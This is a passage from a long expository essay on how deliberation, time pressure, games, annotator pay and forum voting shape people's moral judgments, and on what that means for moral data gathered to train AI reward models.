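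To tell these apart, they took every possible pair of people and checked whether the one who gave the higher rating before also gave the higher rating afterwards. The measure is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ equals 1 if nobody changes places and 0 if as many pairs reverse as stay the same. Goyal and colleagues calculated it for Meta's 2023 forum and for an earlier one on harassment in virtual reality, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Deliberators had a lower τ than controls on 93% of the questions in the 2023 forum and 97% in the earlier one.

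The effect is also small. In the 2023 forum the typical τ was 0.385 for controls and 0.327 for deliberators, which means that about 31 in 100 pairs changed order in the control group and 34 in 100 among deliberators. Some of these pairs were ties that the researchers had to break at random. People who only answered the same survey twice therefore reordered about nine tenths as many pairs as people who also deliberated. This is not surprising given the instability of chatbot ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, and it suggests that much of any individual's "change of mind" may be noise.

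The extra reshuffling may reflect reconsideration, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, but it would also occur if the weekend had confused people or if each small group had pulled its members towards its most persuasive speaker's view. Asking participants again a month later would help separate confusion from reconsideration, because confusion should fade and reconsidered opinions should mostly last.

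A third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, provides some evidence on persuasion. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to label 6,232 statements from the discussions. Support for a proposal rose more in rooms where people spoke more favourably of it. On a scale of 0 to 10, the average rating rose about 0.8 points more in a room where comments averaged halfway between neutral and supportive than in one where they averaged neutral. Even among participants who had said nothing on the topic, the difference was about 0.6 points. The link was stronger where speakers justified their positions, while new ideas made no detectable difference.

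This is consistent with the theory that people respond to reasons, but doesn't establish it. The model scored a statement as well justified if it contained "examples or anecdotes", so a moving story could score well without being a good argument. The event also had no control group, so the discussion may not have caused people to change their minds. They might have done so while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion.

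Deliberation does not reliably reduce or increase polarization. In the virtual-reality forum, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among deliberators but on only two among controls. In the 2023 forum, disagreement shrank on 40 of 44 questions.

### Who comes, who speaks and who writes the briefing

Most people say no to a weekend of discussion. For Meta's 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of these to deliberate and 1,545 took part, which was 39% of those invited and just over 9% of those first interviewed. In the control group, whose members only had to answer a second survey, 74% did so.

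The organisers drew the control group from people who had also said they were interested, so interest in discussion can't explain the difference between the groups. Everyone also took the first survey, so the organisers know what both groups thought at the start. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants and controls began with similar opinions on nearly all the proposals. In Germany they differed significantly on 13 of the 36, though usually not by much. Weighting then corrected for imbalances in the sample, such as the 68% of American participants who had been to college, but it can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend a weekend deliberating for Meta.

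Some participants talk more than others, and critics have long suspected that men, the rich and the educated will dominate discussions and that everyone else will drift towards their views. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues found no drift towards the views of these groups or of the randomly assigned facilitators. A queue and a 45-second limit should also make it hard for anyone to speak at length. Still, in the American college event an average of 28% of participants said nothing on any given topic. The absence of a shift towards privileged participants' views is reassuring about the recorded answers, but people may also want to be heard, and a questionnaire doesn't show whether they were.

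The briefing is harder to defend with data. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes a 2021 national deliberative poll on climate and energy in which 962 Americans changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 questions, with nearly all of the changes towards doing more. One would expect this result if the evidence favours action and people had not looked at it closely, but also if the briefing was biased. Organisers try to prevent bias by asking outsiders to vet the text, giving arguments on each side and inviting experts who disagree. An advisory committee vetted the text for Meta's forum, and academics and non-profit groups did so for the Industry-Wide Forum.

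These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how much a briefing influences opinion. To test that, organisers could write two versions that both pass the vetting and give each to a random half of the groups. None of these polls did so. The Tanzanian documentary is mildly encouraging, since it changed nobody's opinion on its own. In New Haven, though, opinion on the airport shifted before the groups met, and the briefing is one possible reason.

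Vetting also doesn't change the agenda. Meta's participants could say how humanlike a chatbot should be and whether it should be limited to friendship, but any who thought a company shouldn't sell companionship had no proposal to support. Revel and Pénigaud note that critics of polling have long complained that whoever picks the questions has already shaped public opinion. Giving participants better information doesn't address this complaint if the questions stay the same.

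### Fifteen hundred people or forty million clicks

Collecting 40 million decisions through deliberation, as many as the Moral Machine gathered, would take about 700 forums the size of Meta's. The New Haven deliberations, which covered an airport and a tax, cost more than $26,000 in payments to participants alone. Each additional Moral Machine player cost almost nothing once the site was online.

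Comparing the number of participants makes the game look better than it is for estimating what a country thinks. Around 400 people, roughly the number of Americans in Meta's forum, give a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the game's millions of additional players don't make its sample typical of a country. The virtual-reality forum also shows that deliberation can be run in many countries. It had about 200 people in each of 32 countries, while the Moral Machine data allowed comparisons among 130.

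Scale does matter for questions that involve many factors, such as the nine in the game. No group could discuss more than a handful of the possible crashes in a weekend, and a company training a reward model needs judgments on many thousands of replies. Deliberators could instead settle general points, such as whether age should count at all, and leave particular cases to someone or something else. That would save money, but it relies on applying the general points to those cases, which none of these events tested.

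Automated moderation may make deliberation cheaper to run. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national "Deliberation Day" on which people across the United States would meet in small groups before an election, and *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* suggests that software could now make something similar practical. The effects may also last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that a year after a face-to-face event with more than 500 American voters, participants voted differently from the control group. But participants would still need a free weekend, and more than nine in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed for Meta did not complete one.

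## Does more time to think change moral verdicts?

A deliberative poll gives people information, discussion and time together. Time is the easiest of the three to provide, since a website could lock its answer buttons for a minute. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on whether people who think for longer reach different moral verdicts, most of them to test a single theory.

### A fast reaction and a slow sum

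The theory comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene and concerns two imaginary accidents in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the *switch* case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* case, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, yet most people approve of hitting the switch and few approve of pushing the stranger.

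According to Greene's *dual-process theory*, the idea of pushing someone to his death sets off a fast, automatic, emotional reaction against it. Adding up the lives is slow and takes effort, and it only sometimes overrides that reaction. The switch sets off a weak reaction or none, so people usually decide by counting lives. Researchers call the answer that saves more lives *utilitarian* and the answer that follows a prohibition, such as the one against killing, *deontological*. These labels describe the answer and not the motive, so a refusal to push counts as deontological even if the person refuses because she is afraid of prison.

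The theory predicts that people will give more utilitarian answers when they have time to think than when they are in a hurry, especially in cases like the footbridge. If so, quickly collected moral data will be stricter about harming people than the same public's considered judgments, and a model trained on the data will learn the stricter view. Other theories don't predict this. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people mostly reason to justify verdicts they have already reached, in which case extra time should make little difference. Gürçay and Baron think that both answers come to mind at once and compete, rather than one coming first.

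### Four ways to test it

In the simplest test, researchers give one randomly chosen group a short time limit and let another group take longer. But the short limit also leaves less time to read, so some people will answer a question they have only half understood.

In mental load experiments, participants remember a pattern of dots or a long number while they judge, with no change to the time they have. The theory is that remembering uses up the effort needed to weigh lives. Researchers use a forced delay for the opposite effect, making people wait before they answer, often with an instruction to think carefully. They can't tell whether participants spend the delay thinking, and the instruction may hint at the answer the researchers hope for.

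In the *two-response method*, people answer the same question twice, first in a hurry and then at leisure. Bago and De Neys (2019) used it on moral dilemmas. In one of their studies, 101 people gave a first answer against a deadline while memorising dots, then answered again after careful thought. Most people gave the same answer twice, and most of those who ended up with the utilitarian answer had already given it under pressure. On Greene's theory, many people should have started with the prohibition and switched to saving more lives. Some may have been reluctant to contradict themselves a minute later, like the Moral Machine players who left their sliders alone. That could explain why they rarely switched, but not why so many of the hurried first answers were already utilitarian.

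### Trolleys against the clock

Early experiments with deadlines were small and tended to support Greene. Suter and Hertwig (2011) had 67 people answer either under time pressure or after a wait, and told another 80 either to answer fast or to deliberate. In both experiments, people who answered quickly gave more deontological answers to dilemmas like the footbridge, but not to impersonal ones like the switch.

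In Greene's own test, mental load did not change the verdicts of the 82 participants. It slowed utilitarian answers by about three quarters of a second but not deontological ones, which Greene and his colleagues took as support for the theory. But response times are hard to interpret. The Moral Machine's players were slower when a case was close, and Baron and Gürçay reviewed 26 experiments and found that response times do not reliably predict which kind of answer people give.

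Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States to answer four dilemmas either within 35 seconds or only after 35 seconds had passed. The table shows the share who said the action that saves more lives was morally right.

| Dilemma | Within 35 seconds | After 35 seconds |
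|---|---|---|
| Switch: divert the trolley, killing one instead of five | 66% | 59% |
| Fumes: redirect poisonous fumes, killing one patient instead of three | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat: throw a dying passenger overboard to save the rest | 46% | 51% |
| Footbridge: push a stranger to save five | 25% | 15% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.103), and it is in the opposite direction to the one Greene predicted. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about one percentage point fewer utilitarian answers under time pressure to about seven points more. So if hurrying made these people less utilitarian at all, the effect was tiny. In the footbridge case, where Greene's theory predicts the clearest effect, hurried people were significantly more willing to push.

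Careless answers might explain this last result but not the switch result, which moved from 59% to 66%. If 29% of the hurried group had tapped at random, approval of pushing would have risen from 15% to 25%, but the switch result would have moved towards 50%.

A more serious problem is that 35 seconds leaves little time to think. The footbridge story runs to about 120 words, which takes half a minute to read at an ordinary pace. The hurried group had perhaps five seconds left to think, and the delay may have forced the other group to think for only about five seconds, though they could take longer. In a separate session, Tinghög and colleagues checked that time limits can change how people think. They offered a choice between a bowl of 10 jellybeans, where 10% won a prize, and a bowl of 100, where 9% did. A third of hurried people chose the bigger bowl, despite its worse odds, compared with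 18% of those who had to wait. But that session used limits of 7 and 20 seconds, so it can't show that the 35-second limit worked equally well on the trolley questions.

They also tested mental load on 311 Swedish students, who either did a tiring attention exercise or also had to remember seven-digit numbers. This time the difference was in the direction Greene predicted, with 46.0% utilitarian answers under load and 50.7% without it, but again not statistically significant. Sex made more difference than either treatment. In the two experiments combined, men gave utilitarian answers 53.0% of the time and women 44.2%. Anyone who collects such judgments from a mostly male public, as the Moral Machine did, should worry about that gap more than about time pressure.

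### What the studies say together

A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, on sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming someone prevents a greater harm. The studies encouraged or hindered thought in all the usual ways, including deadlines, memory tasks and lost sleep. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). If half of hurried participants give the utilitarian answer, an effect of 0.06 means that 52% or 53% of unhurried participants do. An effect at the top of the interval would mean about 55%.

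Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Almost no small published studies contradicted Greene, as one would expect if researchers or journals had left such results unpublished. One standard correction, which fills in the studies that seem to be missing, moved the estimate to −0.02. Another moved it to −0.11, a significant effect in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction, but that method tends to overcorrect.

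Nearly half of the experiments did not check whether their treatment had changed how people thought, so they may have been poor tests of the theory. Studies with a successful check found an average effect of 0.11, which is just significant. But studies that used only personal dilemmas like the footbridge, where the effect should be largest, averaged 0.03, and those that combined several treatments averaged −0.09. The results also varied more from study to study than chance would explain, so the small average may hide real effects in different directions. Still, the small average makes it unlikely that hurrying people generally shifts their trolley verdicts by ten or twenty points.

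### A Moral Machine crash in five seconds

One set of experiments did find a shift of that size, using the Moral Machine's own pictures. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) showed 807 Americans a self-driving car that had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. Participants were randomly given either five or thirty seconds to choose, with a countdown on the screen. In the five-second group, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% in the thirty-second group.

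These percentages leave out 198 of the 807 participants. The survey software could not enforce the time limits, so Frank and colleagues dropped people in the five-second group who took longer than seven seconds and people in the thirty-second group who took less than seven. But random assignment makes two groups comparable only if everyone stays in them. By dropping slow people from one group and fast people from the other, the researchers compared naturally quick deciders with naturally slow ones.

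In an invented example, each group has 400 people, and having more or less time changes nobody's answer. In both groups, the 100 fastest people sacrifice the pedestrian 10% of the time, the 200 in the middle 30%, and the 100 slowest 50%, for an overall rate of 30%. Dropping the 100 slowest people from the hurried group lowers its rate to 70 out of 300 (23%), and dropping the 100 fastest from the unhurried group raises its rate to 110 out of 300 (37%). The exclusions alone produce a gap almost as large as the published one.

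The example works only if slow deciders are more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian. Two later experiments in the same paper, which did not put one group under more pressure than another, provide some evidence of this. People who took longer sacrificed the pedestrian more often. Thinking may have changed their minds, or they may have already been more willing to do so. In the second case, the exclusions would create a gap between the groups even if time to think had no effect. It would have been safer to compare all participants by assigned group.

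Frank and colleagues' last experiment avoids the problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people judged 28 crashes from each of three perspectives, and the software enforced the limits of five and sixty seconds. If someone ran out of time, the software showed the crash again later, and nobody was excluded. When participants judged as observers, the hurried group chose to sacrifice the pedestrians in 38.8% of cases and the unhurried group in 49.6%. The gap was the same size when they imagined themselves as the pedestrian, but only three points when they imagined themselves as the passenger.

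This is better evidence that a very short deadline makes people more protective of pedestrians. The result is less certain than it looks, because the 10,752 decisions listed as observations came from only 128 people, and each person's 84 answers are bound to resemble one another. The preference for pedestrians was also one of the weakest in the Moral Machine's data.

The result is harder to interpret as a test of Greene's theory. Frank and colleagues read the hurried answers as deontological, arguing that people have learned not to harm pedestrians. But with one life on each side, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either outcome. In a third experiment, with two passengers in the car, 42% to 60% of unhurried people sacrificed the single pedestrian, depending on the perspective they took, compared with 4% to 29% of hurried people. That fits the theory, but this experiment also excluded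 more than a quarter of its participants based on response time. The Danish experiment varied the number of people on each side, so it could have shown whether hurried people pay less attention to numbers, but its main analysis doesn't test this.

The behavioural scientist Dan Ariely is one of the paper's authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (September 2026), journals have retracted two of his other papers over concerns about fabricated or altered data and have published expressions of concern about two more. The car study is not among the four, and in August 2026 Duke University's record of Frank and colleagues showed no correction or retraction. The exclusions are a better reason for caution than doubts about other datasets, which are not evidence against this one.

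### Thinking about what?

A deadline or a delay changes how long people think but doesn't control what they think about. In *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) instead told some participants to trust their gut reactions and others to think of reasons that would justify their answers.

They also used better dilemmas. In a trolley problem, the utilitarian answer always means acting and always means breaking a prohibition, so a person who refuses might care about the prohibition, ignore the numbers or just dislike acting. Ng and colleagues used twelve scenarios in four versions each. In two versions a moral norm forbids the action, and in the other two a norm requires it. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. From the pattern of answers, a statistical model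 estimates three probabilities: C, that the answer follows the consequences; N, that it follows the norm if it doesn't follow the consequences; and I, that the person prefers to do nothing if neither decides the matter. In a trolley-type case, the chance that someone approves of acting is

P = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Thinking about reasons raised N in all three experiments: from 0.40 to 0.49 among 165 online workers, from 0.56 to 0.62 among 249 students, and from 0.61 to 0.67 among 503 people in Britain. This counts against the view that rules come from gut reactions and reasoning serves mainly to add up lives. In the third experiment, another group stopped to think about their gut reactions, and their N was 0.59, about the same as for people who simply followed theirs. The people who looked for reasons did not take significantly longer overall, so the content of their thinking seems to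 have made the difference.

Trolley problems alone would not have shown this. In the student experiment, the formula gives a 44% chance of approving the action for people who trusted their gut (C = 0.29, N = 0.56, I = 0.53) and 43% for people who thought about reasons (C = 0.32, N = 0.62, I = 0.59). The second group paid more attention to both norms and consequences, which pull in opposite directions in a trolley problem. Some of the null results in the meta-analysis could hide similar changes. But only the rise in N appeared in all three experiments, and the meta-analysis found no significant effect on the utilitarian tendency across 12 studies that measured the two tendencies separately with a related method.

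In the instructions, Ng and colleagues also told the reasons group that they would have to explain their answers at the end, and told the others that they would not. People who expect to defend a verdict may fall back on a rule that nobody can criticise.

### Paying to punish

Experiments with money give different results, though they measure what people do rather than what they judge to be right. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. After each round, players could give up some of their own money to make their partner lose some. The partners were in fact computer programs, half of which betrayed the player. The researchers were mainly interested in players who cooperated, were betrayed and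 then paid to punish their partner.

Time pressure made this kind of punishment less common, and pauses for deliberation made it more common. In this game, at least, people in a hurry seem to have kept their money, while reflection seems to have made them more willing to spend it to uphold a norm. In a third experiment, however, players asked to think about their own interests punished less than players asked to think about fairness. So a pause can make punishment more or less common, depending on what people think about during it.

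Having more time doesn't affect other choices about money in the same way. When Tinghög and colleagues let people keep a small sum or give it to a charity, people gave it away in 44.1% of choices made within seven seconds and 46.3% of those made after a seven-second wait. This difference was too small to be detectable. Earlier experiments tested whether people would turn down an unfair share of money, even though refusing left them with less. Hurrying made people more likely to refuse in some of these experiments and less likely in others.

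### Three answers from 119 students

Reflection also moved verdicts away from the utilitarian answer in a small Japanese study. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 119 women at a university five seconds to say whether they should divert the trolley in the switch case. The students then filled in a questionnaire about the dilemma and answered again with no time limit. They then discussed it in groups of three or four for about five minutes and answered a third time. The share in favour of pulling the lever fell from 52.9% (63 students) to 43.7% (52) and then to 37.0% (44).

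All the students answered in the same order and there was no control group, so some of them might have turned against pulling the lever merely because they were asked again. The questionnaire may also have swayed them, because seven of its ten statements gave reasons against pulling the lever and only three favoured saving the five. Of those seven, four were about the dignity and rights of the one, and three were about guilt and responsibility, such as not wanting "to be responsible for victimizing one person".

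Hashimoto and colleagues found that students who were unwilling to take responsibility were less likely to pull the lever, and that this unwillingness had grown by the end of the discussion. Belief in rights and dignity predicted their answers less consistently. The researchers suggest that people in Japan have more reason to fear a bad reputation, but they had no participants from elsewhere for comparison. If they are right about the motive, thinking longer gave these students more time to imagine being blamed. Rawls would not count that as an improvement, because he wanted judges to be safe from the consequences of their verdicts.

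### Does reflection protect against wording?

More time to think might be useful even if it didn't change the average verdict, as long as it made people less sensitive to the order and wording of the cases. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in 2015. People tend to judge the switch case more harshly right after judging the footbridge case. They are also more willing to gamble with lives when the options are worded in terms of deaths rather than lives saved, even if the outcomes are the same.

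Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave such cases to professional philosophers and to academics in other fields. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, which is almost exactly what one would advise someone who wanted to avoid the bias. Order and wording still swayed these participants as much as those who did not wait, and swayed philosophers as much as the other academics. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they had already held a stable opinion, were no less affected.

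The study had far more participants than most in this field (2,686, according to the meta-analysis), so the failure is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the wait was short, and nobody asked the philosophers to discuss the cases or make their answers consistent. Still, the result suggests that a delay before each Moral Machine dilemma would probably have done little to reduce a bias caused by how the game posed its questions, whereas adding a third button changed the answers at once.

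### Where there is nothing to find out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from dilemmas that researchers designed to leave participants nothing to investigate. They tell participants that the trolley will kill five people, that the stranger's body will stop it, and that there is no other way to save them. Participants can't look anything up, ask questions or propose a compromise. Once they understand the story, another minute lets them weigh the same facts again, so it isn't surprising that their verdicts usually don't change.

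Everyday moral questions are seldom like trolley problems. An annotator might compare two long replies to someone wondering whether to report a colleague's petty theft. With more time, she could read both replies to the end, notice that one assumes the colleague had stolen before, and consider what would happen to him if he lost his job. A null result for trolley problems is weak evidence against gains like these, which come from information she could miss if she were rushed.

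Trolley problems also cover only one part of the morality they are supposed to measure. Guy Kahane and other critics point out that utilitarians accept harming one person to save several and also think we should care about distant strangers as much as about our own families. The footbridge case does not test the second belief. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019) found that prompting people to rely on intuition made them less willing to accept harm for a greater good but did not change how impartial they thought they should be. So even where speed changes verdicts about trolleys, it may not change judgments about how much to give to charity, and it would be rash to expect it to change judgments about whether a chatbot should tell a user that she was wrong to stop speaking to her sister.

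## Do play, payment and an audience change moral verdicts?

Hurrying people barely changes their verdicts on trolley problems, so if quickly collected moral data turn out to be distorted, speed alone can't explain much of the distortion. Play, payment or an audience might explain more. The Moral Machine was fun, annotators work for money, and people who post moral verdicts on a forum know strangers will read them. Researchers have studied all three, but seldom with moral questions, and they have often measured whether people enjoyed answering rather than what they answered.

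### Surveys with coins and avatars

Market researchers began adding game elements to questionnaires because people kept abandoning dull ones. This *gamification* ranges from rewording a question as a challenge to sending the respondent's avatar through a fantasy land. *A review of issues in gamified surveys* (Keusch and Zhang, 2017) found that most studies reported more fun, interest or satisfaction. It was less clear whether game elements changed people's answers or stopped them from skipping questions and quitting. *Effects of gamification on participation and data quality* (2013), a trial with over 600 people, reported that some game elements had compromised the data, although the designers could fix this without making the survey dull again.

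Newer trials have mixed results too. Suleymanov and Lebedev (2024) gave 128 students a web survey with or without emojis and motivating memes. The students were more attentive to the version with memes, but the quality of their answers was the same. In *Real-time incentivizing survey completion with game-based rewards in experience sampling research*, Dejonckheere, Verdonck and colleagues (2024) had 193 people report their psychological states repeatedly in daily life, and gave some of them virtual coins for each survey. The coins raised response rates only among people who often spent them, who may have been keener to begin with. They also made answers slightly less reliable.

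Games can drive people away as well. *Gamified online surveys* (Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid, 2023) asked Swiss residents to weigh ten objectives for managing wastewater, which took up to an hour. In the gamified version, respondents played a candidate for mayor who defended their priorities in a bar. Among people who opened each version, 45% finished the plain survey and 30% finished the game. A server crash explains part of the gap, and the two versions ran about half a year apart. But some people quit because choosing an avatar seemed "unsafe and not serious" to them.

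If people who dislike games leave a game and people who bore easily leave a questionnaire, the two formats will record different verdicts even if play changes nobody's mind.

### The same dilemma as a game and as text

Lyreskog, Pavarini and colleagues (2022) came closest to a direct test with moral questions in *Testing Design Bioethics Methods*. They randomly assigned British teenagers to a narrative game or a plain survey with equivalent questions, both about technology that predicts mental health problems from people's online activity. One question was whether to tell your parents or friends about a risk assessment. Players felt more immersed, enjoyed themselves more and thought they had learned more about the ethics than survey-takers did, but both groups rated their answers as equally true to themselves.

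Lyreskog and colleagues don't report whether the two groups chose differently, which is the comparison that matters here. The groups may also no longer have been comparable, because players had to return to the survey tab after the game and the software excluded the many who didn't, leaving 103 players and 198 survey-takers. No published experiment seems to have randomly presented the same moral dilemmas as a game or as plain text and compared the verdicts.

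Virtual reality experiments offer indirect evidence. Some people act in a simulated scene, while others (or the same people at another time) read the dilemma and say what they would do or approve of. The table gives the share who sacrificed one person to save more, from the review by Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*.

| Dilemma | Participants | In virtual reality | In text |
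|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Switch | 60 | 82% | 77% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 54% | 41% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |

All five differences point the same way, but most are small enough to be due to chance, given so few participants. The exception is the 50-point gap in *Virtual Morality*, between the share of people who pushed the man in the simulation and the share of readers who judged the push acceptable. Only 10% of readers said they would push him themselves. The researchers suggest that seeing the five people about to die makes doing nothing feel worse. Participants also knew that the man was virtual, which might have made pushing him easier. In two studies of driving dilemmas, with 85 and 93 participants, it made little difference whether people used virtual reality or a flat screen, or whether the scene was realistic or in text.

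These simulations test vividness more than play, since nobody earns points or shares a result. Points themselves affect moral choices. For *The Great Fire*, Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023) built a game about a cinema usher in 1940s Australia whose decisions include whether to steal from a sleeping man and whether to sacrifice one child to save three. Some players saw a meter that scored each option as good or evil. When the right choice was obvious, players ignored the meter if it scored the wrong one as good. In ambiguous cases they tended to follow it, provided its earlier scores had matched their intuitions. *Good vs evil* (Thwaites 2023), Macquarie University's account of the study, reports that about 10% of players stole whatever the meter showed.

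A game can influence people's verdicts on hard cases if it gives them moral scores, which the Moral Machine didn't do. There is almost no evidence on whether playfulness itself distorts moral verdicts.

Games do have advantages. The teenagers' game reached 7,337 people aged 16 to 18, mainly through social media, and few teenagers would have volunteered for a questionnaire about data privacy. Almost all of the players clicked every optional button that gave them facts, which suggests that they were willing to think.

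*The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer platform that combines play with money and other people. Players, who may be humans or bots, move down a branching diagram, and the endpoint they reach determines how many points each of them gets. Every choice is timed, and players who run out of time lose points. In paid studies, the points are converted into money. The instructions present the choices as moral decisions that may affect real people, but they set no objective, so players decide whether to maximise their own score. Researchers can adjust the timer, the value of a point and the share of bots without programming, which would let them vary one feature and hold the others fixed. However, the platform records how people treat one another, and someone who keeps most of the points may still think it wrong to do so.

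### What a flat fee rewards

Most annotators earn a fixed fee per item or per survey, so working faster raises their hourly pay. For example, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, paid £1.95 for a survey that took the typical participant 14 minutes, or about £8.36 an hour. Someone who skimmed the stories and finished in seven minutes would have earned £16.71 an hour. Attention checks limit skimming, but a person can pass them and still read carelessly.

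Low pay often gives annotators good reason to hurry. Hara and colleagues (2018) studied 3.8 million tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, long a main source of labels for AI research, and estimated that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. Paying more doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When Mason and Watts (2009) varied the fee for sorting images and solving word puzzles, better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate.

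Those tasks had right answers, and nobody seems to have paid annotators different rates for the same moral judgments and compared the results. The case against flat fees therefore rests on the inference that a hurried annotator may miss the paragraph where a chatbot's advice goes wrong.

### A bonus for agreeing

When several people label the same item, some payment schemes give a bonus to those who match the majority, on the theory that careful people agree with one another more often than careless ones. This is sensible for counting cars in a photograph, but on a moral question it rewards people for guessing what others think.

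Suppose an annotator reads a chatbot's reply that encourages a man to read his teenage daughter's diary. She thinks the reply is harmful, but expects 70% of annotators to call it acceptable. She gets a 5p bonus if her answer matches the majority of three other annotators. The chance that at least two of the three say "acceptable" is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%, so "acceptable" earns her 3.9p on average and her honest answer 1.1p. Over 200 such items, honesty costs her about £5.70. With eleven other annotators instead of three, the majority would say "acceptable" 92% of the time, and she would lose even more by answering honestly.

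If two thirds of the people who share her view make the same calculation, a 70 to 30 split becomes 90 to 10 in the data. A reward model using the standard formula would then score "acceptable" 2.2 points above "harmful" instead of 0.85. No one could detect the problem from the labels, because agreement between annotators, the usual sign of quality, would have gone up. The bonus can also produce a majority for a view that few people hold, if the annotators all wrongly believe that the others hold it.

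The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a remedy in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person gives an answer, predicts how others will answer, and earns a bonus if their answer is more common than people predicted. Say 30% of annotators call the diary reply harmful, but the average prediction was 20%. "Harmful" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while "acceptable" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, so annotators with the minority view have a reason to report it. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in large groups, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, but the proof assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

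Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes on factual questions about a website. The two that most improved accuracy were Prelec's scheme and one that penalised workers for disagreeing with their peers. Conformity bonuses can therefore improve accuracy on questions of fact. How often they distort moral labels is unknown, but it would be fairly easy to find out by offering the bonus to a random half of annotators.

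### Choices with victims

Real money or a real victim can also give a choice real consequences. Most moral data record what people say about hypothetical cases, which Rawls excluded from his considered judgments.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people choose differently when a dilemma seems real than when they only imagine it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, 192 students first answered hypothetical dilemmas online. In the laboratory, some of them faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the one. The shock was fake, but participants didn't know that. Other students only imagined the situation and said what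 they would do. About 84% of those facing the cages pressed the button, while 66% of those imagining them said they would.

People's answers to the earlier trolley-style dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the real button. However, 84% made the same choice, which left little variation to predict, and someone's view on killing a stranger may have little to do with how he treats mice. Plunkett and Greene (2019) disputed the claim about prediction, though they agreed that hypothetical judgments can't replace the study of real decisions. Greene's own dual-process theory rests largely on hypothetical dilemmas. Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had made such comparisons years before, without using mice.

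A follow-up used human victims. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early version of the study, 438 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a painful shock and shocking a third person instead. The later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports that hypothetical answers predicted these choices moderately well. When participants faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly so that the same people wouldn't suffer twice. The Moral Machine couldn't record this concern, because every crash in it had new victims. The concern resembles the rule of alternating between groups, which was the least popular of the impartial rules when Paulo and colleagues asked about imaginary cars.

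FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) found that people were more willing to let someone be shocked in return for money when the shocks and the money were real than when both were imaginary. Making a moral question real may add not only real consequences for other people but also the personal stake that Rawls wanted to keep out.

### A forum that votes on blame

On Reddit's forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with a label and usually a reason. They can ask for more information, or blame the poster, the other side, both or neither. The Moral Machine had no "neither" option. Readers vote on the comments, and after 18 hours the label on the top comment becomes the official verdict. The forum has 2.8 million weekly visitors, according to Chen and colleagues.

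AI researchers like this material because the dilemmas are real, detailed and free, but they often discard answers that don't blame exactly one side. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) kept only comments that blamed the poster or cleared the poster and blamed someone else, which left 51,776 judgments of 1,618 dilemmas. It then compared how people's verdicts split with how language models' verdicts split when the models answered repeatedly. The splits were similar when people mostly agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, often because the models kept giving the same answer. People asking for advice on such dilemmas probably most need to hear that opinion is divided.

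The votes are a worse record of opinion than the comments. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments on a social news site a single upvote, and these ended up with scores 25% higher on average. If moral verdicts behave the same way, a comment that gets an early vote is more likely to become the official judgment. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes for this reason. That helps, although commenters can also read earlier comments before writing their own.

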